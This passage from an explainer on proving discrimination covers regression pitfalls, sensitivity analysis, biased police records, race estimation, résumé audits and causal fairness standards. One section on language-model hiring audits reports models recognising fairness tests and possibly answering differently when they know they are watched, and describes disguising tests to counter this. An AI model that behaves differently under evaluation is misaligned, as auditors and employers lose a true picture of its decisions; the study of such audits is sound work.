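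This is sound statistics as well as sensible law, because omitted-variable bias arises only if the missing factor also differs between the races. Some counties paid less than others, but the government had evidence that black employees were not concentrated in those counties. If so, county differences could not explain the gap. The gap rose from $384 to $475 when the employer's own expert added job performance rankings to his model, although that calculation was missing a fifth of the data. The employer kept saying that many factors influence pay, but never showed that including them would make the gap disappear.

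Some lower courts have turned this into a rule. The Second Circuit's *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ* (1988) requires a defendant who attacks a regression for omitting factors to show that including them would have weakened the evidence of a pay gap.

A regression with three controls helped win one case, and a model with 230 did not win the other, because the two cases required proof of different things. The employees alleged that a single employer habitually underpaid black staff, and an average over its staff is direct evidence of a habit. McCleskey had to prove what happened in one trial, and an average over many cases is less direct evidence of that.

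### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Analysts can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, even though they cannot tell from the records whether one exists.

Suppose that the hiring firm also values some trait that its records omit, such as willingness to travel. If the trait raises an applicant's chance of a job by 25 percentage points, and is 20 points more common among men than among women with the same certificate status, then it creates a gap of

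0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

or 5 points, which is the whole of the apparent direct effect. The firm's hiring might look like this:

| Applicants | Men with the trait | Women with the trait | Hired if they have it | Hired if they lack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 60% | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| Without the certificate | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |

Here the firm treats men and women identically. It still hires 45 percent of men and 40 percent of women with the certificate, and 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women without it, the same rates as in the real records.

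The expert can judge whether this excuse is plausible by comparing the hidden trait with traits that can be measured. The certificate, the most important qualification on file, raises the chance of a job by 35 points and is 20 points more common among men. For the excuse to hold, a hidden trait with the same imbalance would have to matter about 70 percent as much as the certificate. A trait that raised the chance by only 10 points would have to be 50 points more common among men. An employer that relied on something so important ought to be able to name it, and perhaps to produce interview notes that mention it.

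A weaker hidden trait could make the result statistically uncertain. With 2,000 applicants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. A trait 20 points more common among men would bring the lower end to zero if it raised the chance of being hired by 7.5 points, because it would then account for 1.5 points of the effect. The trait might instead be more common among women. If it were 20 points more common among them and raised the chance of being hired by 25 points, the true penalty for being a woman would be 10 points instead of 5.

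Khademi and colleagues use a version of sensitivity analysis for matched pairs. Two applicants with similar recorded traits should have the same odds of being the woman in the pair. The analyst starts with equal odds, then supposes that a hidden trait makes one applicant's odds two times the other's, then three times, and so on, and notes the factor at which the result might no longer be statistically significant. The higher that factor, the harder it is to attribute the result to a hidden trait.

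The problem may be smaller when a computer makes the decision, because the analyst can get a full list of the factors the program used, whereas no such list exists for a jury. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes New York's investigation of the Apple Card, a credit card whose customers accused its lending algorithm of favouring men. For each complaint, the bank could identify the reasons for its decision, such as the applicant's income, debts or missed payments. The regulator's regression analysis found no unlawful discrimination.

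### Nobody to compare

Regression will produce an estimate even when the records contain no comparable people. Suppose another firm receives 100 applications from men at each of three levels of experience, and 100 from women at each of two of those levels but none at the third.

| Experience | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 5 years | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
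| 10 years | 60 of 100 | No applicants |

Wherever men and women can be compared, they are equally likely to get a job. But an expert who fits a standard regression, with sex and a straight line for experience, will report that women are 4 percentage points less likely to get one. The men with ten years' experience make the line too steep, so the model's predictions for everyone else are wrong.

The expert can easily detect this failure by counting the men and women in each category or, if there are too many categories, by using the rest of each applicant's file to estimate the probability that the applicant is a woman. An applicant whose probability is close to 0 or 1 has few counterparts of the other sex. Khademi and colleagues discard people who are too different from everyone in the other group, then check that the remaining men and women are similar on average before comparing outcomes.

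However, the estimate then covers fewer people. In this example, discarding the men with ten years' experience gives the correct effect of zero for everyone else, but no calculation can show how the firm would treat a woman with ten years' experience until one applies.

A more flexible model can avoid assuming that relationships follow a straight line. Ferrara describes a test that uses such a model to remove whatever the measured features explain about a ranking, then looks for any remaining association with the protected attribute. Ferrara also explains that auditors can calculate the smallest disparity they could reliably detect for a group of a given size. If only eight women in a firm's records have ten years' experience, a finding of "no significant difference" for them is very weak evidence of equal treatment.

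### Records that begin with a stop

Police forces record the people they stop, but seldom the people they see and don't stop. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show that this omission can hide discrimination in how police treat people after stopping them.

Suppose that in a city where black and white residents behave alike, the police stop 100 white people, all for threatening behaviour. They stop 300 black people, 100 for the same behaviour and 200 for trivial reasons. They use force on 20 of the white people, on 30 of the black people who behaved threateningly and on 10 of the other 200. In the stop records, the police used force in 20 percent of stops of white people and 13 percent of stops of black people, so they seem to have been gentler with black people. But if those 300 black people had been white, the police would have stopped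 only 100 of them and used force on 20, so race accounts for half of the 40 uses of force against black people.

Controlling for behaviour would reveal part of this, because force was more common against black people who behaved threateningly. It would still miss the ten people who should never have been stopped, since the records contain no comparable white people.

Knox and colleagues prove that if the police discriminate in choosing whom to stop, analysts generally cannot determine the effect of race on the use of force from stop records without strong, untestable assumptions. This is true even of the effect among only the people in the records. But with an outside estimate of how many stops were discriminatory, an analyst can calculate a range for the effect. When Knox and colleagues reworked published results this way, they found that the usual method could severely understate racial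 bias in policing or miss it.

This seemed to threaten every study of prosecutors and judges too, since they deal only with people whom the police have already arrested. Gaebler and colleagues replied in 2022 that later decisions can still be studied if the analyst considers only the effect of race after the arrest. They asked how the prosecutor's perception of an arrested person's race affected the decision to charge. Estimating this effect requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, black and white suspects do not differ in other ways that influence prosecutors, but the arrests themselves need not have been fair.

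The estimate depends heavily on those recorded facts. For example, suppose the police arrest white people mostly on strong evidence and black people often on weak evidence.

| Evidence | Share of white arrests | Share of black arrests | White suspects charged | Black suspects charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 68% | 60% |

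At each level of evidence, prosecutors charge black suspects 10 percentage points more often. If the records include the strength of the evidence, the analyst will find this gap, however biased the arrests were. If the records leave it out, prosecutors will seem to favour black suspects by 8 percentage points.

Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged similar black and white suspects at similar rates. This is therefore evidence against discrimination in charging only if the case files contained most of what the prosecutors relied on. Knox and colleagues considered everything that follows from an officer's first sight of a civilian, while Gaebler and colleagues considered one later decision, so both can be right.

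Employers can create the same problem by deleting the applications they reject at the first screening. If women needed stronger CVs than men to reach an interview, a study of the interviews alone may find equal treatment, or even a preference for women. The remedy is to keep every application and analyse the screening as well.

### When nobody recorded race

Many organisations do not know the race of the people they make decisions about. Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 American legal actions over allegedly discriminatory algorithms and found this was a recurring obstacle. In 2007, the insurer Allstate settled a claim that it had overcharged minority customers, but it could not identify which customers to notify because it kept no records of race. Credit law discourages many lenders from collecting such data, since they may not consider race when they lend. Mortgages are an exception because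 a federal statute requires lenders to report data on them. A class action against Navy Federal Credit Union cites research based on those reports.

Investigators often estimate race from names and addresses. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

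The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For example, if 60 percent of people with a given surname are black and 40 percent are white, and one in every 1,000 black people in the country and three in every 1,000 white people live in a given district, then multiplying each surname percentage by the matching district figure gives relative weights of 0.6 for black and 1.2 for white. A person with that surname in that district therefore has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one in three, chance of being black. In its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to measure the racial balance of its audiences with a privacy-protecting version of this method.

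Mistakes in estimating race distort the measured gap in approval rates. If a lender approves 31 percent of white applicants and 19 percent of black applicants, but a random fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the measured gap will be about 7 points instead of 12. Mistakes are not usually random, though. The method is more likely to misclassify black people who live in mainly white districts. If they are richer than other black applicants, the people it classifies as black will be poorer than black applicants as a whole, and the lender may look worse than it is.

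It is also risky to control for neighbourhood when the estimate of race comes partly from neighbourhood. Among people in the same district, only surnames are left to distinguish one race from another, and many surnames are common to several groups. An analyst should at least carry the uncertainty about each person's race through to the final result, which will widen the margin of error. Chien and colleagues say that investigators still lack good methods for this. It would be better to ask a random sample of applicants for their race and measure how often the estimates are wrong. (In a direct claim, the race that matters is the one the decision-maker perceived, which may differ from both.)

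### When the causal graph is uncertain

All of these methods depend on a causal graph, because an analyst must know whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider before deciding how to handle it. Some researchers try to learn the graph from the data. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that experts in a discrimination case start with a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the correlations, and then ask specialists in the field to correct the arrows.

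*Causal Humility* shows how much the first step can depend on the choice of algorithm. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran three standard algorithms on US census income data that researchers often use to test fairness methods. PC drew a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes, including ones through marital status and working hours. GES, which looks for the graph with the best statistical score, also drew a direct arrow from sex to salary, but found no route from race to salary. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it treats fewer paths as definite. It found a definite causal path to salary from only one protected attribute, marital status.

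A missing arrow from race to pay means only that GES found no route between them among the variables it had, and the data contain no measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education. An analyst who had run only GES might still have reported that race does not affect pay. Some errors are easy to correct. For example, an arrow from salary to race must be wrong, because a person's salary cannot influence their race. Disputes about the order of marriage, working hours and occupation are harder to settle, because each can affect the others.

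Zanna and colleagues propose limiting what people may do with such findings. Analysts would attach a "Causal Card" to every causal claim about fairness. The card would list the graphs they considered, the assumptions that matter and the factors they could not measure. It would also label the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The organisation would then have to record what it decided to do and why. Nobody could certify a system as fair just because one graph shows no unfair path.

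This is a reasonable practice, and it would suit an expert report as well as a company's internal audit. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge its weakness, which is that it provides no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to consider. They also point out that an organisation may exaggerate uncertainty to delay fixing a problem. A sensitivity analysis makes that harder, because it replaces a general doubt with a specific number that the other side can challenge.

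But a court must decide the claim even when the causal graph is uncertain. Because the burden of proof differs, the same uncertainty may cause the claimant to lose in the United States and the defendant to lose in Britain or the EU.

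## Testing the decision-maker or the model by experiment

A researcher who can run an experiment doesn't need the whole causal graph. Suppose she writes the job applications herself and randomly gives each one a name associated with one of two groups. No hidden trait can then differ systematically between the groups, and every kind of application occurs in both, so she can always make a comparison. She also knows about the applications that an employer discarded at first glance, which its own records may omit. However, she can study only invented applicants, and usually only the first stage of hiring.

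### Paired résumés

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and in each pair they randomly gave one a typically black name and the other a typically white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because most holders of those names were black but many people did not see them as black names.

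Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews. The actors knew what the study was about, so they might have behaved differently without meaning to, and two people are never quite alike. Paper résumés avoid both problems, but they measure callbacks rather than job offers, and they miss jobs that people find through friends.

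Sending an employer four résumés reveals very little about that employer, so for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 84,000 applications to only 108 large companies. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, with four pairs of applications per job. The companies contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with black names.

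The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap. Most companies discriminated mildly and a few heavily, and the worst fifth accounted for almost half of the contacts that black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 points even though men and women did equally well on average. A study of the labour market as a whole would therefore have found no sex discrimination.

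Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. The gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explained the differences.

### What the results prove

Even 1,000 applications give only a rough estimate of the gap in contact rates at one company. With 500 applications in each group and a contact rate of 24 percent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.7 points if the contacts were independent. Comparing applications for the same job reduces the error, but a company with an average gap could still easily show no statistically significant difference. If 108 companies were tested at the usual 5 percent level, about five would appear to discriminate by chance even if none did.

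Kline and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies they named as discriminators. At a rate of 5 percent, they could name 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, of which about one might be a mistake. This is strong evidence about those 23, but it does not show that the other 85 treat applicants equally. Even a company with no gap in callbacks might discriminate at the interview.

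The evidence about any one applicant is much weaker. In the Boston and Chicago study, about 94 of every 100 résumés with black names got no callback. If the same 100 résumés had carried white names, fewer than ten would have got one. The name could therefore have caused at most about one in ten of the rejections, and possibly as few as one in 29. On this evidence, none of the rejected applicants could show that race more likely than not made the difference.

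The result from a single vacancy is weak evidence of discrimination. White names did better at 111 of the advertisements and black names at 46. If luck and differences between the résumés explain the 46, and favour each group equally often, they also explain about 46 of the 111, or four in ten.

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that proof of a discriminatory pattern supports an inference that any particular decision made while the pattern lasted followed it. The employer must then explain the individual rejections. An experiment on one company is good evidence of a pattern, and much better than the Georgia death penalty figures, which combined the decisions of hundreds of juries. But Kline and colleagues are unsure whether a court would find such an experiment sufficient on its own, and they expect it to be more useful for deciding which companies to investigate.

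### Running the same case twice

An auditor can submit the same application to hiring software twice, changing only the name from Greg to Jamal, and compare the decisions. This is as close as anyone can get to observing both potential outcomes. An auditor can't test a human recruiter this way, because she would notice the identical résumés.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this approach on 14 large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked each model for a yes or no on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted the white name and rejected the black one in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The pairs with equal decisions contain no information about its direction, so the standard test (McNemar's) uses only the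 others:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the name made no systematic difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. (Several pairs shared a job advertisement, which makes the test slightly too confident. Allowing for this did not change the conclusion.)

The name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent, which is far more than the average gap suggests. In a real case, each of those applicants could say that a different name would have changed the result. But some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, since a model might also decide differently about Greg and Brett. An auditor should also swap names within one racial group. If that changes about 5 percent of decisions too, then most of the 1,396 changes show that the model is erratic, and only the imbalance between the 953 changes in one direction and the 443 in the other is evidence that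 race affected the decisions.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers each time it is submitted. Auditors often reduce this variation by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but this does not remove all of it, and an employer may use a different setting. When answers vary, the auditor has to compare probabilities of acceptance. If a model accepts Greg 70 percent of the time and Jamal 60 percent, she needs about 350 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

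A successful test establishes that the name, at least, was a but-for cause of the outcome. In Britain, that would be most of what a direct discrimination claim requires. In the United States, an employer could still argue that it never intended to treat anyone differently, because it did not know how names affected the model's output. That argument is weaker once the employer has seen the test results.

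### How to run a test, and how it can fail

A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose a signal of the protected attribute, such as a name or a graduation year, and check what it conveys.
2. Hold the rest of the application fixed. If the model compares several applicants, rotate their order.
3. Repeat the test over many résumés, jobs and names, with several runs of each if the answers vary.
4. Estimate the effect with a margin of error, and compare it with the effect of a harmless change.
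5. Correct for the number of comparisons.

Correcting for the number of tests often changes the conclusion. With 14 models, the simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 14, which gives 0.0036. Two of the models that seemed to favour black names in the study by Gao and colleagues had p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, so their results are not significant after correction. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that make decisions, only four of 34 results remained significant after correction.

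A name can suggest more than race or sex, including social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little connection between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference in callback rates between names of the same race and sex. Class therefore seems to have mattered little to human recruiters, but a language model may have learned other associations from its training text. Hispanic names also suggest where a person was born, according to *AgentFairBench*.

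The presence of a name can itself affect scores. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), the model Qwen 3.7 Max gave résumés lower scores whenever they included a surname, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only one group's résumés with anonymous ones would therefore have suggested a bias against that group, even though scores fell for all three.

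Swapping Greg for Jamal on a résumé does not change other proxies for race, such as the address, school or clubs. A model that marks down applicants from a mainly black college will pass the test if both versions of the résumé list the same college. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removed names from résumés but left subtler social and cultural markers, and the 18 models it tested still ranked the eight groups in a broadly similar order. Deleting names is therefore a poor guarantee of equal treatment, as is passing a test that changes only names.

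**The applicants may not be typical.** Leavitt gives the example of a French study that compared Muslim and Christian job applicants. To isolate the effect of religion, the researchers gave both groups a Senegalese background. This left out the people the French debate is mostly about, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. The estimate is valid for Senegalese applicants but may not apply well to others.

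**The test may not resemble real use.** In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models that scored whole résumés consistently gave some racial groups higher scores than others. When the models saw only another model's one-sentence evaluation of each applicant, the scores still changed with the name, but no group scored higher overall. An employer whose software summarises résumés before scoring them would therefore learn little from a test that scores whole résumés.

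A model may also behave differently when it is obviously being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking. The models declared a tie every time, as they did when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. The results cannot distinguish whether the models declared ties because they had identified a test or because the applications were identical. In either case, the ties are not evidence of how the models would rank real applicants.

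Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test. They gave the models applicants of different quality and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level and in each position. No single request then looks suspicious, and the effect of race only emerges across many of them. The models now described the request as a fairness test in just 2 percent of open answers. (With multiple-choice answers the figure was 70 percent, but it was 74 percent for requests with no racial difference in them, so the question itself was suggesting the answer.)

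### Language models that screen applicants

Early audits found large biases. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. White names did better 85 percent of the time and female names only 11 percent, HR Dive reported. These figures measure how often a group did better, not by how much.

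An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), asked five models to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with qualifications assigned at random. All five favoured women, and most scored black men below white men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, gives the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

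| Name suggests | Score compared with a white man | Change in chance of reaching 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White woman | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black man | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35 percent of applicants scored at least 80 points. A drop of 1.4 percentage points from such a rate would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule, but that rule is irrelevant to a claim of direct discrimination by a black man who would have passed under another name.

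The table also shows that an audit can easily miss an effect if it tests for race without separating the sexes. With equal numbers of men and women, black applicants average 0.04 points above the white man and white applicants average 0.11 above, a difference of only 0.07.

Of the models Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Title VII sets the same standard for everyone, so a white man would have as good a legal claim over a rejection by such a model as a black woman would over a rejection by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

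Vohra and Ravikiran found even smaller differences in the models they tested, which include GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate of yes decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for black names than for white names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Ratings were 0.05 points higher for black names on a five-point scale.

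To check whether their test could have detected a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size in the triage data. The test reliably detected the larger biases, but not ones as small as those in dispute. In hiring rankings, extra data let them rule out a penalty as large as an earlier study had reported, but they could not rule it out in lending or triage.

### Why the audits disagree

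Differences between generations of models explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training first pushed models towards favouring minorities and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. They favoured white names in 2023 and black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But this is only three models, and nobody outside the companies can check what changed in the training.

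The model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the audits found opposite gender preferences in the same model. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found it favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. One team asked the model for a score out of 100, and the other asked for a yes or no on a named company's vacancy. The résumés, names and perhaps the exact version of the model also differed, so it is impossible to tell which difference reversed the result.

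Results can also depend on whether the model compares applicants or rates them one at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models that had to choose between two CVs favoured the woman across 70 professions. When they rated CVs one at a time, the gender difference was negligible. A forced choice turns even the slightest preference into a decision. Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed ties, found no such contrast between ratings and rankings.

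The order in which applicants are listed can affect their ranking as much as their names do. In the disguised rankings, applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same measure, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure that the effect of order was larger. If an auditor always lists the white applicant first, she will mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

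An experiment can recreate the problems of past records. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the sample, black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse, because the black names in that part had ended up on weaker applications than the white names. Comparing black and white names on the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) suggests that employers cannot use a general ranking to find the least biased model. Its ten audit tools all detected bias in ten leading models, but they disagreed on which models were worse. Results can also depend on the job. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of Indian names on scores, but some signs of one for particular combinations of model and job. The sensible course is for employers to test the model they use, with their own instructions and for their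 own vacancies.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

A name test gives every applicant the same qualifications, so it cannot show how much of the gap between real groups comes from differences in qualifications. *PopResume* tries to address this with 60,884 invented résumés that match the American population. It uses census and survey data to set how sex, race, age, education, experience and home state are combined for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Seven models (one tested on both text and images) scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

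The study then splits the effect of sex or race into three parts: a direct effect, an effect through education and experience, and an effect through name and state. It counts the second as potentially justifiable and the third as discrimination by proxy. For the text résumés of accountants, two of the models gave these results, where a positive number favours men:

| Model | Total | Direct | Education and experience | Name and state |
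|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.0 | −6.2 |

In six of the study's 120 test cases, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have shown no difference. Only six cases showed an effect through qualifications alone, while 53 showed an effect through both qualifications and proxies.

*PopResume* reports a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no photograph and did not state the applicant's sex or race. These effects are hard to believe, because a model that sees only the text can respond to sex only through something in the text, such as the first name, and that ought to count as an effect of the name. The likely explanation is that *PopResume* sorted names into a few groups, such as typically male, typically female and neutral, to make the calculation manageable.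 Any information about sex that a name carries beyond its group then ends up in the "direct" effect. Large effects of opposite sign, like Gemini's 5.3 and −6.2, are also to be expected when two variables are so strongly correlated that the analysis can't separate them. Swapping the names would have been a more reliable way to measure their effect.

The results for photographs make more sense, because a photograph reveals sex and race directly. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons. The researchers have not yet planted known biases to test whether their method recovers them. Until they do, the total effects are more trustworthy than the split into direct and indirect effects.

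### Who sees the advertisement

Some people never apply for a job because an algorithm did not show them the vacancy. They do not appear in the employer's records, and most will never know that they were not shown it. An advertiser may ask a social network to show a job to all adults in a city, but the network's software selects which of them see it, partly by predicting who will respond.

Suppose women make up half of the eligible audience for a driving job advertisement but only 35 percent of the people who see it. The software may have steered the advertisement towards men. But women might also have been online less that day, other advertisers might have outbid the employer for their attention, or more men than women might hold the right licence.

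To test whether an advertising network skews the delivery of job advertisements by sex, an auditor can run two advertisements at once, with the same budget and target audience. The two jobs should need the same qualifications but currently employ different proportions of women, as with delivering pizzas and delivering groceries. If 35 percent of the people who see one advertisement are women and 50 percent of those who see the other are, neither qualifications nor the time of day can explain the 15-point difference. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used this design in 2021 and found a skew on Facebook that qualifications did not explain, but no such skew on LinkedIn. Men and women may still differ in their interest in the two employers, and a network could offer that as a justification.

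Meta, which owns Facebook, settled the Justice Department's case over housing advertisements by agreeing to measure its audiences and to reduce the difference, by sex and estimated race, between the eligible audience and the people who actually see an advertisement. Chien and colleagues describe this remedy as new. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. The eligible audience is a fair benchmark for housing because nobody needs a qualification to look at a flat, but qualifications would matter for jobs. The group Real Women in Trucking has complained that Meta's software selects the audience for job advertisements by sex and age.

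### Who can run the tests

Anyone with a modest budget can test a general-purpose language model. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, sent 40,726 requests to models that companies sell access to. The products that employers buy are harder to test because an outsider usually does not know which model a product contains, what instructions it gets or what score an applicant needs, all of which can change the result.

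Applicants can sometimes run a test themselves. The EEOC sued iTutor, a tutoring company whose software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, a woman the company had rejected reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. Few cases are this simple. One retry is enough to detect an age limit, but detecting a model that deprives a group of two interviews in every hundred would take thousands of applications.

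Kline and colleagues note that it is unsettled in the United States whether organisations that send in large numbers of false applications can sue over discrimination against people who do not exist. Some public bodies have clearer powers, such as New York City's human rights commission, which has a mandate to test employers and landlords.

Employers and software vendors have the best access to hiring models, but they have to repeat the tests whenever a model changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes automating this with a program that generates matched résumés and measures gaps in how the model treats them before each release. This would be cheap compared with a lawsuit, but the company would decide which tests to run and whether to publish the results.

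Chien and colleagues found that when agencies or claimants demand a company's records, the company's answers are often incomplete because it keeps poor documentation or withholds information. Academic methods tend to assume that the auditor has all the training data and a working model, but an investigator may have only fragments of code, a log of when each version of the model went into use and a sample of past decisions. She needs to reconstruct the version that rejected the claimant, which may have been out of use for years, and show that her reconstruction behaves as the original did.

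A plaintiff seeking damages also has to connect the test to real losses, with figures for actual people. A laboratory result on invented résumés does not show how many applicants the software turned away, who they were or what the jobs were worth.

When one company's score feeds into another's, an experiment can easily start too late to detect a disparity in the first score. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose software scores rental applicants, partly because it relied on credit scores. They argued that black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower credit scores, and that these scores are a poor guide for tenants with housing vouchers because the government guarantees much of their rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it treats voucher holders. An auditor who changed only the names on the applications would have left the applicants' credit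 scores unchanged, so SafeRent's software could have passed the test.

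## Causal fairness standards for models

An auditor can swap the names on a job application to test whether the name affects a model's answer. The model's developer must decide more broadly how much sex or race may influence the answer by any route, including schooling, experience or credit scores. Since 2017, researchers have proposed formal standards for this influence. Most of these standards limit some causal effect of the protected attribute on the model's output, so a developer can train a model to meet the standard and an auditor can check a finished model against it.

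Suppose the hiring firm trains a model on its past decisions and the model reproduces them, recommending 310 men and 190 women. The table compares this model with two others that also make 500 recommendations.

| Model | Certified men | Other men | Certified women | Other women | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies past decisions | 45% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 12 points |
| No direct effect of sex | 42.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 7 points |
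| Demographic parity | 39% | 4% | 46% | 11% | 0 |

The second model gives men and women with the same certificate status the same chance. This removes the 5-point direct effect but leaves the 7 points that women lose because fewer of them have the certificate.

The third model removes the whole 12-point gap, but only by adding a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour, which cancels the 7 points they lose through the certificate. A certified man now has a lower chance than a certified woman and could bring a direct discrimination claim. More generally, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that training a model until the raw gap is zero almost never controls the separate causal effects behind it.

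### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a model counterfactually fair if its prediction about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X=x, A=a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ is the model's prediction and X is the rest of the person's record. U stands for background factors that none of the recorded variables cause, such as natural talent. The subscript A←a′ means that A takes the value a′ and everything that depends on A changes with it. The calculation has three steps:

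1. Use the person's record to infer the background factors.
2. Set the attribute to the other value in the causal model.
3. Work out the new record and the new prediction from the same background factors.

This is a *mutatis mutandis* comparison between Clara, the academic with 12 papers, and the man she would have been, who has 18.

The simplest way to meet the standard is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect. Leaving out the attribute is not enough, as Kusner and colleagues show with an imaginary car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges people of that race. Let a driver's taste for red be X = U + A, where U is aggression and A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others. The insurer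 can recover aggression as X − A only if it knows the driver's race. If it sets premiums by aggression, a member of that race will pay a different premium from someone of another race with the same taste for red.

In the hiring example, counterfactual fairness removes every effect of sex on hiring. If nothing confounds sex and hiring, it removes all 12 points, 5 from the direct effect and 7 from the effect through the certificate.

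Now suppose the firm has just bought a factory staffed mainly by women, in a town without a training college, and many of these women apply. Their sex did not cause them to live there, but among the applicants sex now correlates with living in that town. If the town accounts for 3 of the 7 points, counterfactual fairness removes only 9 points, and the model may keep using the town. In the example of the 42 conservatives and 18 liberals, a counterfactually fair model may keep the whole 24-point gap if family wealth shapes politics.

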